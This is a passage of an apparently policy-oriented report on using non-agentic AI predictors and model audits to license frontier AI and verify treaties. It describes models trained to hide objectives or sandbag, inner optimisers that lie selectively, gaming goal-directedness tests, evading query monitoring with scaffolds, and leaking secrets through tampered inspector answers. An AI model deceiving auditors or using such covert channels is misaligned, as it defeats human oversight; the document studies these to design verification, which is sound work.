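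Self-fulfilling forecasts are difficult even for an honest predictor, because the right answer depends on what it publishes. Suppose the laboratory has a 20% chance of leaving if the published forecast is zero, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 40%, since 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. If several forecasts would stay correct, the scaffold picks one by a written rule, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm. Inspectors can mostly avoid the problem by asking about past events, such as whether a training run last March produced an agent, because publishing the answer can't change what happened.

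### The safety theorem

A training process with no incentive to produce a dangerous predictor might still produce one by accident. Bengio and colleagues define "dangerous" in terms of a harmful event that the designers name in advance. Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of that event compared with silence, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor is dangerous if the answers that pass this filter together still raise the odds beyond a limit that the designers set. At any step of training,

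P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training, when predictors' weights are random, some share of the predictors that match the ideal posterior about equally well is dangerous. *R* is the largest such share at any level of error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are really small.

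The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot ruin the health of 100 people, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, making 10,000 errors in the same direction. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence is unlikely, because a network that overlooks slow manipulation once will probably overlook it repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common than they expect if the errors that matter hardly affect the training score.

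They argue that *C* should be small because nothing in the training directly favours the dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only if they happened to be correlated with something that does affect it, such as how quickly the score improves.

| What the argument needs | Status for a real neural network |
|---|---|
| Data that separates claims from facts, and a predictor that reads statements as people intend them | Bengio and colleagues set out requirements but no finished method, and call for tests of their assumptions about meaning |
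| Training that leads towards the Bayesian posterior | They assume this happens with enough computing power, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior |
| No influence of consequences on training | Engineers can look for explicit rewards in the code, but the formal property is hard to certify from a predictor's behaviour |
| A small *R* | Sampling could disprove it but could not confirm it |
| A small *C* | Nobody can calculate it directly |
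| A guardrail that would be safe if the predictor were perfect | Many harmless answers may add up to harm, so somebody has to check or assume this for each use |
| A neutral prior and neutral data | They assume this and exclude deliberate selection |

Readers who doubt that *C* is small can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it becomes safe if the guardrail would be safe with a perfect predictor. But this is little help to an inspector assessing a predictor trained on a limited budget. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, which seems a fair description.

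### When one wrong answer is enough

The theorem is less useful to an inspector than to the operator of a chatbot, because it covers harms that need many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude isolated honest mistakes, but a single false "no violation" about the data centre hosting a secret project could be enough to let the project finish. In the chatbot example, a 1% chance of error shrinks almost to nothing over 10,000 answers, but it stays at 1% for a single verdict.

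Inspectors could split the verdict into many questions about different days, machines and employees, so that a false all-clear would require many wrong answers. This helps only if the errors are fairly independent, and when the questions are all about one developer's logs, the same gaps in those logs will often affect many of the answers.

A developer could also search for the predictor's mistakes. If training converges as Bengio and colleagues assume, the predictor will very rarely give overconfident answers to the questions it normally receives, but they accept that exceptions can remain after any finite amount of training. Someone with a copy of the predictor could try thousands of cover stories until one worked. This is a reason to keep the predictor away from the developers it is used to judge, although they will understandably want to examine it first.

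The guardrail could also withhold answers that treaty inspectors need. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but the guardrail estimates a 30% risk of harm from releasing that number, so the user gets no prediction. Suppose instead that the predictor puts the chance that a state has trained a banned agent at 95%, and the guardrail estimates that the news could start a war. If the designers counted war as a harmful event, the scaffold might withhold the verdict. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the safe option, and say that uses where silence carries risks need a separate analysis. Treaty inspection is one of those uses. Governments would have to agree beforehand on which harms justify silence, and even then they would probably read a withheld verdict as an accusation.

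### What LawZero has built so far

Nobody appears to have published test results for a trained Scientist AI predictor. The 2026 paper is theoretical. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, by masking some of the activity or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from all three families tested could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use such masking during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is being trained. This is worrying for anyone who wants to test models, but it doesn't show how well Scientist AI works.

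LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its product would be, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

These early products may differ from the design in the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues specify a predictor that does not start from a pre-trained language model, because such a model has already learned from text that mixes claims with facts. But according to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, Bengio's early work was to build on open-source models, and one of LawZero's managers told Patriquin that she hopes to integrate its methods into other companies' systems. Bengio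 and colleagues think that experiments with an adapted language model could provide evidence for their approach, but an inspectorate that bought an adapted model could not rely on the theorem.

LawZero now has much more money to build Scientist AI. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero will spend on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the contributions as C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. NVIDIA had already donated computing resources in July. The stated purposes do not include treaty inspection, though a working guardrail would provide much of what an inspector needs. The sum is still small by industry standards. Investors valued OpenAI at US$852 billion in March 2026, well over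 a thousand times as much.

### A monitor as capable as the agent

The gap in resources matters because Bengio's 2025 paper requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it watches. A more capable agent might find a harmful plan that the guardrail mistakes for a harmless one. If the leading companies keep improving their agents, LawZero will have to keep improving its guardrail to match, even though those companies can spend far more on computing power.

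Inspection may demand less of a predictor than acting as a guardrail does. A guardrail has to judge every action before the agent takes it, perhaps millions of times a day. An inspector might have only a few hundred statements to judge in a month, and could use far more computing power on each one by averaging over more of the Explainer's proposals. Recognising that a training run is producing an agent may also be easier than training that agent, much as a treasury can detect forged banknotes without being better at forgery than the criminals.

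However, a developer who wants to hide a run can ask its best agent to design the disguise. The inspector's predictor then has to detect what that agent has hidden, which is again a reason for the predictor to be as capable as the agent. Using more computing power on each answer cannot fully make up for knowledge that the predictor did not acquire in training. The inspectorate would need to get its predictor from someone who can afford to train one, and the companies that can best afford it are among those it would inspect.

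In theory, a weak but honest predictor would at least indicate when it is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues suggest turning probabilities into three answers: "true" near 1, "false" near 0 and "unknown" in between. With too little computing power, such a predictor should answer "unknown" more often, and inspectors could then ask for more logs or visit the site. Bengio similarly claims in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system may withhold what it knows but will not lie. This is probably the most useful property an underfunded inspector could hope for, but LawZero still has to demonstrate it. A developer could also exploit it by making its logs so confusing that the predictor always answers "unknown".

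### Whether a strong predictor would stay a predictor

Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable system with a lasting goal to seek resources and protect itself, because both are useful for almost any goal. Accurate prediction might be such a goal, and a system pursuing it could make the world easier to predict or prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training never rewards such behavior. The predictor gets a better score only by matching what the fixed data support, and steering the future does not change those data. The predictor also keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

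This reply works for goals that training rewards directly, but a network might develop a goal that nobody rewarded. An inner optimiser is a part of a network that searches for ways to reach its own goal because doing so happened to help during training. It could answer accurately almost everywhere and lie only when a lie served its goal. Bengio and colleagues answer that these lies would have to form a coordinated pattern, that such patterns are rare and that training penalises the errors. This answer again depends on *R* and *C*. It is plausible, but a network that lied only when it served its goal would lose very little in its average score.

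A related worry is that a network's answers may leave out things it has learned. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer partly solves this because it must put its reasons into words, and those reasons must improve the predictions. A plausible explanation with no bearing on the answer would create inconsistencies that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge that can't be put into words could remain hidden, and finding it might require tools that examine a model's internals.

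Others doubt that a pure predictor could be capable enough to matter. Good researchers run experiments, search for information and use tools, all of which involve choosing actions. Bengio and colleagues would leave these choices to the scaffold, whose goals people can read and audit, and use the predictor to judge whether each step is safe. This division is sensible, but the theorem covers only the predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents that contain the predictor, and of interacting predictors, to later work. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions. An enforcement body would therefore have to inspect the scaffold as carefully as the predictor, and again after every update.

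Governments would also have to watch their own behaviour. Consequence invariance forbids engineers from choosing between versions of a predictor based on the effects of each version's answers, but governments could make the same choice later without changing the training code. If they replaced a predictor whenever its verdicts embarrassed an ally, they would end up keeping the versions whose errors suited them.

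## Assessing a model before it is licensed

In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio urged governments to license frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, as they already license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Under the proposal in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, safe to deploy. They would also have to carry liability insurance and report every security incident.

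A worldwide licence looks distant. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. But according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), President Trump told the General Assembly the day before Bengio spoke that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The United States also has no domestic licensing. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, argues that no American authority can require independent tests before deployment or halt a dangerous project.

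The European Union has gone furthest towards licensing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and obtain access to them from their developers. Developers can still sell a model without the Commission's approval, but the Commission can already demand much of the access that a licensing authority would need.

No law in force appears to restrict agency itself. The AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition of an AI system but sets no limit on it. Bengio's proposed licence depends on whether a system is dangerous, and a system can be dangerous without being much of an agent. So to decide whether a submitted model was a prohibited agent, a regulator would first need a definition of one and then a test for it.

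A predictor could help with the test by estimating the probability that the model meets the definition, based on the results of experiments on the model, its training records and perhaps its internal workings. An imperfect predictor is better suited to licensing than to treaty inspection, because in licensing the developer carries the burden of proof. If the answer is "unknown", a licensing authority can withhold the licence until the developer supplies better evidence, whereas a state suspected of violating a treaty usually carries on as before.

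However, a cautious regulator will also reject some permitted models. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 5 are prohibited agents, and the test flags 80% of prohibited models and 20% of permitted ones. If the regulator rejected every flagged model, it would turn away 4 prohibited models and 19 permitted ones, and still license one prohibited agent. These numbers are invented, but the published experiments suggest that a detection rate of 80% would be good.

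### Measuring goals from behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn his idea into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. In simplified form,

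*G* = max over β of E[ Σ ( log *p*β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

*d* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. *p*β is the behaviour to expect from an agent that pursues the goal with competence β. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The sum runs over all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. Taking the best β means that a system that pursues the goal clumsily still counts as an agent.

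Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal "get the cheese" therefore gives an 80% probability to the mouse walking towards the cheese, and its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% probability yields log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

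The score measures evidence, so it grows with the number of decisions. If the first mouse makes ten such choices and gets eight right, its behaviour is about 7 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under the coin toss. Ten correct choices out of ten would be 1,024 times as probable. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because such reliable avoidance is not accidental either.

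MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. They also prove that an agent with a goal for next week must look goal-directed about tomorrow, if its actions today can affect next week only through tomorrow's situation. The second result is encouraging because a regulator cannot test a model for years to find its long-term goals.

Another test of the measure used a small simulated world in which an agent walks along a cliff in the wind. The agent's score fell towards zero as its choices became more random, as it should. Enlarging the target area also lowered the score for the agent's actual goal, even though the agent was still behaving perfectly. Almost any behaviour reaches an easy goal, so reaching it is weak evidence of trying. A regulator would therefore have to set tasks that a system is unlikely to complete by luck.

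There are serious obstacles to using this measure on a large model. The calculation may be infeasible outside small worlds, and the regulator has to run the system in an environment rather than just study records of it. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the regulator chooses to measure. If the regulator doesn't think of the outcome a model pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. If the regulator counts the model's own words as the outcome, almost any model looks like a perfect agent, since we can always invent a goal of writing exactly those words. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on its text would not be very informative. So somebody has to give the model something to act on before the regulator can measure its agency, and the regulator is then measuring the model together with its scaffold.

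### Tests on language models

A model may fail at a task because it cannot do it or because it does not try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's result with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

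In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model measures a single block when that is its only task. From this they calculate how high its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. If random towers averaged 15 cm, careful ones would reach 17.5 cm and the model managed 16.5 cm, it would have achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2.5 cm improvement, for a score of 0.6.

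"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with no more than five blocks. The models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score captures a real trait of each model.

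These models are old now, and newer ones may well try harder. A more lasting limitation is that the method only measures how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues say they did not look for goals the model might have acquired in training. A model with a secret goal could score low because its goal had little to do with building towers. The score also changed when they told a model to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter, so a developer might be able to get under a legal limit by adding one discouraging sentence to the standard instructions, which a customer could then delete.

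In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. It is hard to tell from the moves alone whether the model "wanted" keys in any interesting sense or had merely learned that keys in mazes tend to be useful.

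Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. They used the probes to recover a rough map of the maze, with the positions of the model and the goal, and some of the moves the model was planning. The model's actions mostly fitted this internal map. This method gives a regulator a second source of evidence, which is valuable because a model with the wrong goals may behave well during testing. But the researchers already knew the true values of what they trained the probes to find, such as the location of the goal square, and a regulator looking for an unknown goal would have no such values to train a probe on.

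### Models that read other models

An activation oracle is a language model that answers ordinary questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, build one in three steps:

1. They make a copy of the model they want to study.
2. They run the original on some text, record its activations and insert these into the copy's own processing, next to a question in plain English.
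3. They train the copy to answer correctly, on about a million examples.

The training questions are simple. Some ask what instructions the original model had received, some ask whether a statement is true, and many ask which words came just before or after the recorded passage. Training takes only about 90 hours on a single high-end chip for a model with 70 billion parameters.

A harder test for the oracle is to find something that the original model conceals. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained for a guessing game, in which the model's output contains hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, the oracle identified secret instructions, written in code, that a model was following. It succeeded 59% of the time,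 compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, a simple prompting trick did better than the oracle without using the model's activations.

An oracle can also compare two versions of a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine, mixed with plenty of normal conversation. They then gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. On average, the oracle's answers were good enough to identify the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but not to establish that something was wrong with the model. A licensing authority could use this comparison if developers had to submit earlier versions of their models along with the final one.

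An activation oracle is close to a predictor in the sense used here, because it answers questions and takes no actions, but a regulator could not treat its answers as the calibrated probabilities that Scientist AI is supposed to give. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when they have little information, because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

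Later work has improved the oracles and found new problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving the training conversations and using activations from several layers of the network at once. It also explains that the oracles are hard to evaluate because an oracle may reconstruct the text that the original model was reading and answer from that, in which case its answers reveal nothing that the regulator could not have read directly. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to report particular concepts, even though those concepts can be present in the activations.

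Blind spots are a good reason not to let developers supply the oracle. A developer could train one to read everything well except what the developer wants to hide. Even an oracle trained in good faith starts as a copy of the model being assessed, or of an earlier version of it. A regulator might prefer an unrelated model, and Karvonen and colleagues mention studies in which this worked. But they also mention evidence that models explain their own workings better than those of other models, so the regulator would probably lose some accuracy by choosing an independent one.

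### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game, using a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in how its training awarded points, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the objective.

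That is a good result, but four teams are too few to calculate a detection rate or to separate the effect of access from the teams' skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same problem in a later game, where ten models hid their abilities from a single team of auditors. The same people cannot play such a game again, because they know the answer. In the later game, questioning the models without looking inside them was not enough to identify the ones that were hiding something. This matters for a regulator whose only access is through the interface that paying customers use.

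In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to the model, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers created each behaviour using either example conversations or thousands of documents describing it, and trained the models not to reveal it using either a milder or a stricter method (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

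The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
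| A helper model writes many passages for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model writes many conversations in which the suspect plays the user | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the auditor writing each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
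| Changes to the suspect's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Activation oracles helped with some models. In one group of models that express scepticism about AI laws, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 14 of 16 with an oracle. But tools that read or changed activations never did as well overall as the best prompting methods, and they made the auditor slightly worse on the models with the stricter training.

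The way a model was trained made the largest difference to the auditor's success rate. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The models in the hardest group had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stricter training against revealing it. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who wanted to get a prohibited agent past a regulator would presumably train it to be at least as hard to audit.

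These figures also overstate how well the auditor would do for a regulator, who has to reach one conclusion rather than ten. The auditor knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate. False alarms seem likely, because models with the "honesty" adjustment often admitted to faults they did not have. Repeating the audit would mostly have turned up the same behaviours again. Through chat, the auditor found an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but hardly ever found the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff.

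However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to use the tools better. Most of the 14 behaviours are also narrow habits, whereas a prohibited agent would by definition pursue goals through many actions. Such an agent might be easier to catch, because there would be more behaviour to observe, or harder, if it understood what the regulator was looking for.

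### Auditors without goals

The auditor in AuditBench is an agent. It pursues a goal, using each answer to decide what to ask next. An activation oracle only answers the questions it is given. A regulator who does not want to rely on agents would keep the oracle and replace the auditor, so we need to know what the auditor contributes.

An auditor can follow up on what it notices. In one audit, the suspect model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic when it played the part of a user. The auditor noticed this, compared how the model treated people from different companies, and discovered favouritism. A predictor that had read only the first transcript might have put a high probability on favouritism if asked, but somebody would have had to think of the question. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but coming up with the right one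 is hard. In another audit, the tools pointed fairly directly to programming contests, but the auditor still failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

Drawing out a model's abilities takes even more trial and error. To find out whether a model can run a long project by itself, a tester has to give it tools, watch it fail, fix whatever made it fail and try again, perhaps dozens of times. A predictor cannot carry out these attempts itself, though it can analyze their results.

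AuditBench gives some reason to think that an auditor's freedom to choose is less valuable than it sounds. The best tools left the auditing agent fewer choices. When the agent had to write its own passages for the audited model to continue, it did not use the tool in two thirds of the runs. When a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts and a program ran them all, the success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points. The agent could still give the helper a hint and follow up on the results, but much of the gain came from a procedure that a regulator could write down in advance.

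People could also run experiments that a predictor proposes. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and has time for one of two experiments. The predictor estimates how likely each experiment is to produce a suspicious result (the numbers are invented):

| | If the model has a hidden goal | If it does not | Chance of a hidden goal after a suspicious result | After an unsuspicious result |
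|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |
| Experiment B | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |

Experiment B produces a suspicious result more often, but that result hardly changes the regulator's estimate. An unsuspicious result would lower the estimate almost as much as one from Experiment A, but the regulator would get one only about 18% of the time. Experiment A is the better choice. A person approves it, a technician or a simple program runs it, and the predictor updates its estimate and ranks the next set of experiments. LawZero's Explainer could suggest what to look for.

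This would be slower than using an agent. An audit of 200 sequential experiments could take weeks if a person has to approve each one, while an agent might finish in an afternoon. The regulator could save time by approving experiments in batches, but experiments in the same batch could not build on each other's results. Medicines spend years in trials before approval, so a few weeks of delay does not seem like a strong objection to auditing frontier AI this way before licensing it. Human auditors may also be no worse than agents at the job. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reported severe limitations in automated auditors and concluded at the end of 2025 that people were still better at detection. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer be true.

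If the regulator lets a program choose and run the highest-ranked experiment without asking anyone, the program and the predictor together form an agent. It would be a fairly low-risk agent, because people could read its goal in its code and it could only send prompts to a model on an isolated computer. A sensible law might allow it, but the regulator would then have to distinguish acceptable agents from unacceptable ones, which is harder than banning all of them.

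### Agency added after the licence

Even a perfect assessment of a model might not show whether it will be part of a prohibited agent, because the agency can come from the scaffold, which may not exist yet when the regulator examines the model.

After the regulator licenses a predictor that only returns probabilities, a customer could turn it into an agent by writing a short program. For example, the program could list ten ways to increase the customer's sales and ask the predictor how likely each one is to work. It would then carry out the most promising one, such as sending an email or changing a price, record what happened, and start again. Bengio and colleagues concede that somebody could do this with their own system.

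The predictor's weights, the numbers fixed in training, are the same as when it passed. An activation oracle would find no goal of increasing sales in it, because the goal is in the program. On the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, the predictor scores zero as long as its answers cannot affect anything, while the predictor and the program together could score very high. Both results are correct, but the regulator tested only the predictor, and the customer has deployed it together with the program.

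A developer can also easily change the model itself after approval. Sheshadri and colleagues created a hidden behaviour in AuditBench with only 6,000 conversations and one pass of light additional training. In principle, the regulator can detect such changes by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and comparing it with the running model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model on secure hardware that can confirm that the weights and code match the evaluated versions. But a fingerprint of the weights does not reveal a new scaffold, because adding one leaves the weights unchanged.

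One response is to license the whole system, including the scaffold built around the model. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, calls for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it, in Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The whole system is the right thing to examine because that is where the agency is. But regulators would have far more work, because thousands of businesses may build scaffolds around one model and change them every week. A regulator could perhaps examine the few most powerful systems and publish simple rules for the others.

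The regulator could instead assume the worst, build the strongest scaffold it can around each submitted model, and refuse a licence if the result is a prohibited agent. Everitt and colleagues tested models without elaborate scaffolds, so their scores are weak evidence of how models would do on such a test. But a capable enough model would probably fail, because a program can use accurate forecasts of the effects of actions to choose actions, and more accurate forecasts make it a better agent. Under a strict worst-case test, the regulator would therefore refuse a licence to Scientist AI if it worked as well as LawZero hopes. Like a strict cap on computing power, the test would rule out the safe alternative along with the agents.

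A licence could also set conditions on how people use the model. The developer would keep the weights on its own servers, forbid customers to build certain kinds of agents and store records of their queries for the regulator. A second predictor, controlled by the regulator, could be more useful here than in the original assessment. It could read the records and estimate whether a series of questions about prices, emails and sales comes from a person making plans or from a program carrying them out. Regular timing, and questions that depend on the results of earlier steps, would point to a program. Without automated review, the regulator could check only a small sample of the millions of records.

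A customer could get around this by spreading the questions over many accounts or several companies' models, or by adding random delays. The developer might also have little interest in catching its best customers. But disguising every question makes an agent slower and more expensive to run, and the large businesses that would otherwise deploy such agents openly have a lot to lose if the regulator catches them. Licence conditions could therefore work reasonably well for these businesses, and a predictor would make the conditions much easier to enforce.

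None of this works if the developer publishes the weights. Anyone could then run the model on their own computers, with any scaffold, and leave no records for the regulator to read. A licence meant to prevent agents would probably have to forbid publishing the weights of highly capable models, and the same condition would have to apply to Scientist AI.

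## An AI inspector that rival states could both trust

A regulator can demand a model's weights from a company that wants a licence, but no government would hand its most advanced model to a rival. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suggest a way round this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Two countries would jointly design an AI system, the "evaluations bot", to examine each other's models in a data centre that both trust. The bot would report only the result. It is one example of a wider class of mechanisms in which an AI system analyses secret data and releases a single harmless conclusion. Scher and Thiergart rate the class's feasibility as medium and expect development to take one to four years.

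Forethought suggests the same idea when it describes arms inspectors who would not leak, but it offers no design. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both sides can check every byte of a program to confirm that it stores and transmits only the result, which they cannot do with a human inspector. This works for an ordinary program, but not for a language model. Both sides can confirm that they have the same file of weights, but nobody can tell how the model will behave by reading that file.

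### One inspection from start to finish

The most detailed account of such a go-between is *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind. In its example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' passwords unencrypted, but the business wants to keep its code secret. So a model reads the code and the database, and can answer only "yes" or "no".

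States could use the same procedure to verify compliance with a treaty. Suppose again that the treaty bans reinforcement learning on tasks of more than 100 steps, and the verifier wants to know whether a particular training run broke the rule.

1. The two governments agree on the model, the question, the files that the prover must supply and the permitted answers.
2. While the training run is going on, the prover publishes digital fingerprints of its code, data and weights. A fingerprint does not reveal what is in a file, but any later change to the file would produce a different one.
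3. Experts from both sides prepare a sealed computer. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with the model built into it, which the experts X-ray, compare with the blueprints and place in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A more ordinary version uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that other software cannot read and that signs a statement of which program it is running.
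4. The prover loads the encrypted files. The sealed computer decrypts them and compares them with the fingerprints.
5. The model reads the files and answers. A separate, very simple program releases the answer if it is "yes" or "no", and blocks anything else.
6. Both governments receive the answer. The operators then cut the power to wipe the memory, so that nothing carries over to the next inspection.

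The second step is difficult because matching fingerprints show only that the prover has not altered the files since they were fingerprinted, not that its chips ever ran them. To confirm that the chips ran them, the verifier needs evidence from the data centre, such as data from network taps and random samples of the work.

The procedure also doesn't ensure that the test is good. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes protocols for checking that models, data and code comply with an agreement, but takes the tests as given. Both governments could be certain that the right test ran on the right files and still have little idea whether it detects agents.

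### What 1,000 answers give away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the answers to 1,000 inspections reveal at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for one short sentence. They usually reveal less. If the verifier is already 95% sure that each run is legal, an answer carries about 0.29 bits on average, and 1,000 answers carry about 290 bits.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Nobody could copy it through the answers, since even 1,000 full bits are only one 8-billionth of the model.

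Some valuable secrets are tiny, though. An encryption key often has 256 bits, so if the verifier's spies had already stolen an encrypted copy of the weights, 256 yes-or-no answers could be enough to decrypt it. Twenty-four answers could locate a building in a country the size of China to within a square kilometre, because 24 halvings divide an area into almost 17 million parts.

Honest answers about training tasks wouldn't reveal a key or the location of the building, but somebody could tamper with the inspector so that its answers carry a message. Sending a key this way would be conspicuous, because about half the answers would have to be "yes". The location would need only three false alarms in 1,000 inspections. There are about 166 million ways to choose which three, so the choice can encode 27 bits, which is more than enough. To everyone else, it would look like an excellent inspector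 with a false alarm rate of 0.3%. The prover can make this much harder by removing from the files addresses, dates and anything else that the question doesn't require.

Information can also leak through more than the content of the answers. If an answer could arrive at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments, its timing could carry another ten bits. The sealed computer should therefore release every answer at a fixed time. The governments also have to decide in advance what a crash means, because otherwise it becomes a third possible answer. Shumailov and colleagues warn that power use and electromagnetic emissions can reveal secrets too.

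The verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack notes that a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge, and that a prover who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. The verifier would therefore want to encrypt its tests. But then the prover can't be sure that they concern the treaty, since a yes-or-no answer could instead reveal whether its code uses a certain trick to speed up training. Limiting the number of inspections would at least keep such leaks small.

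### A first working version

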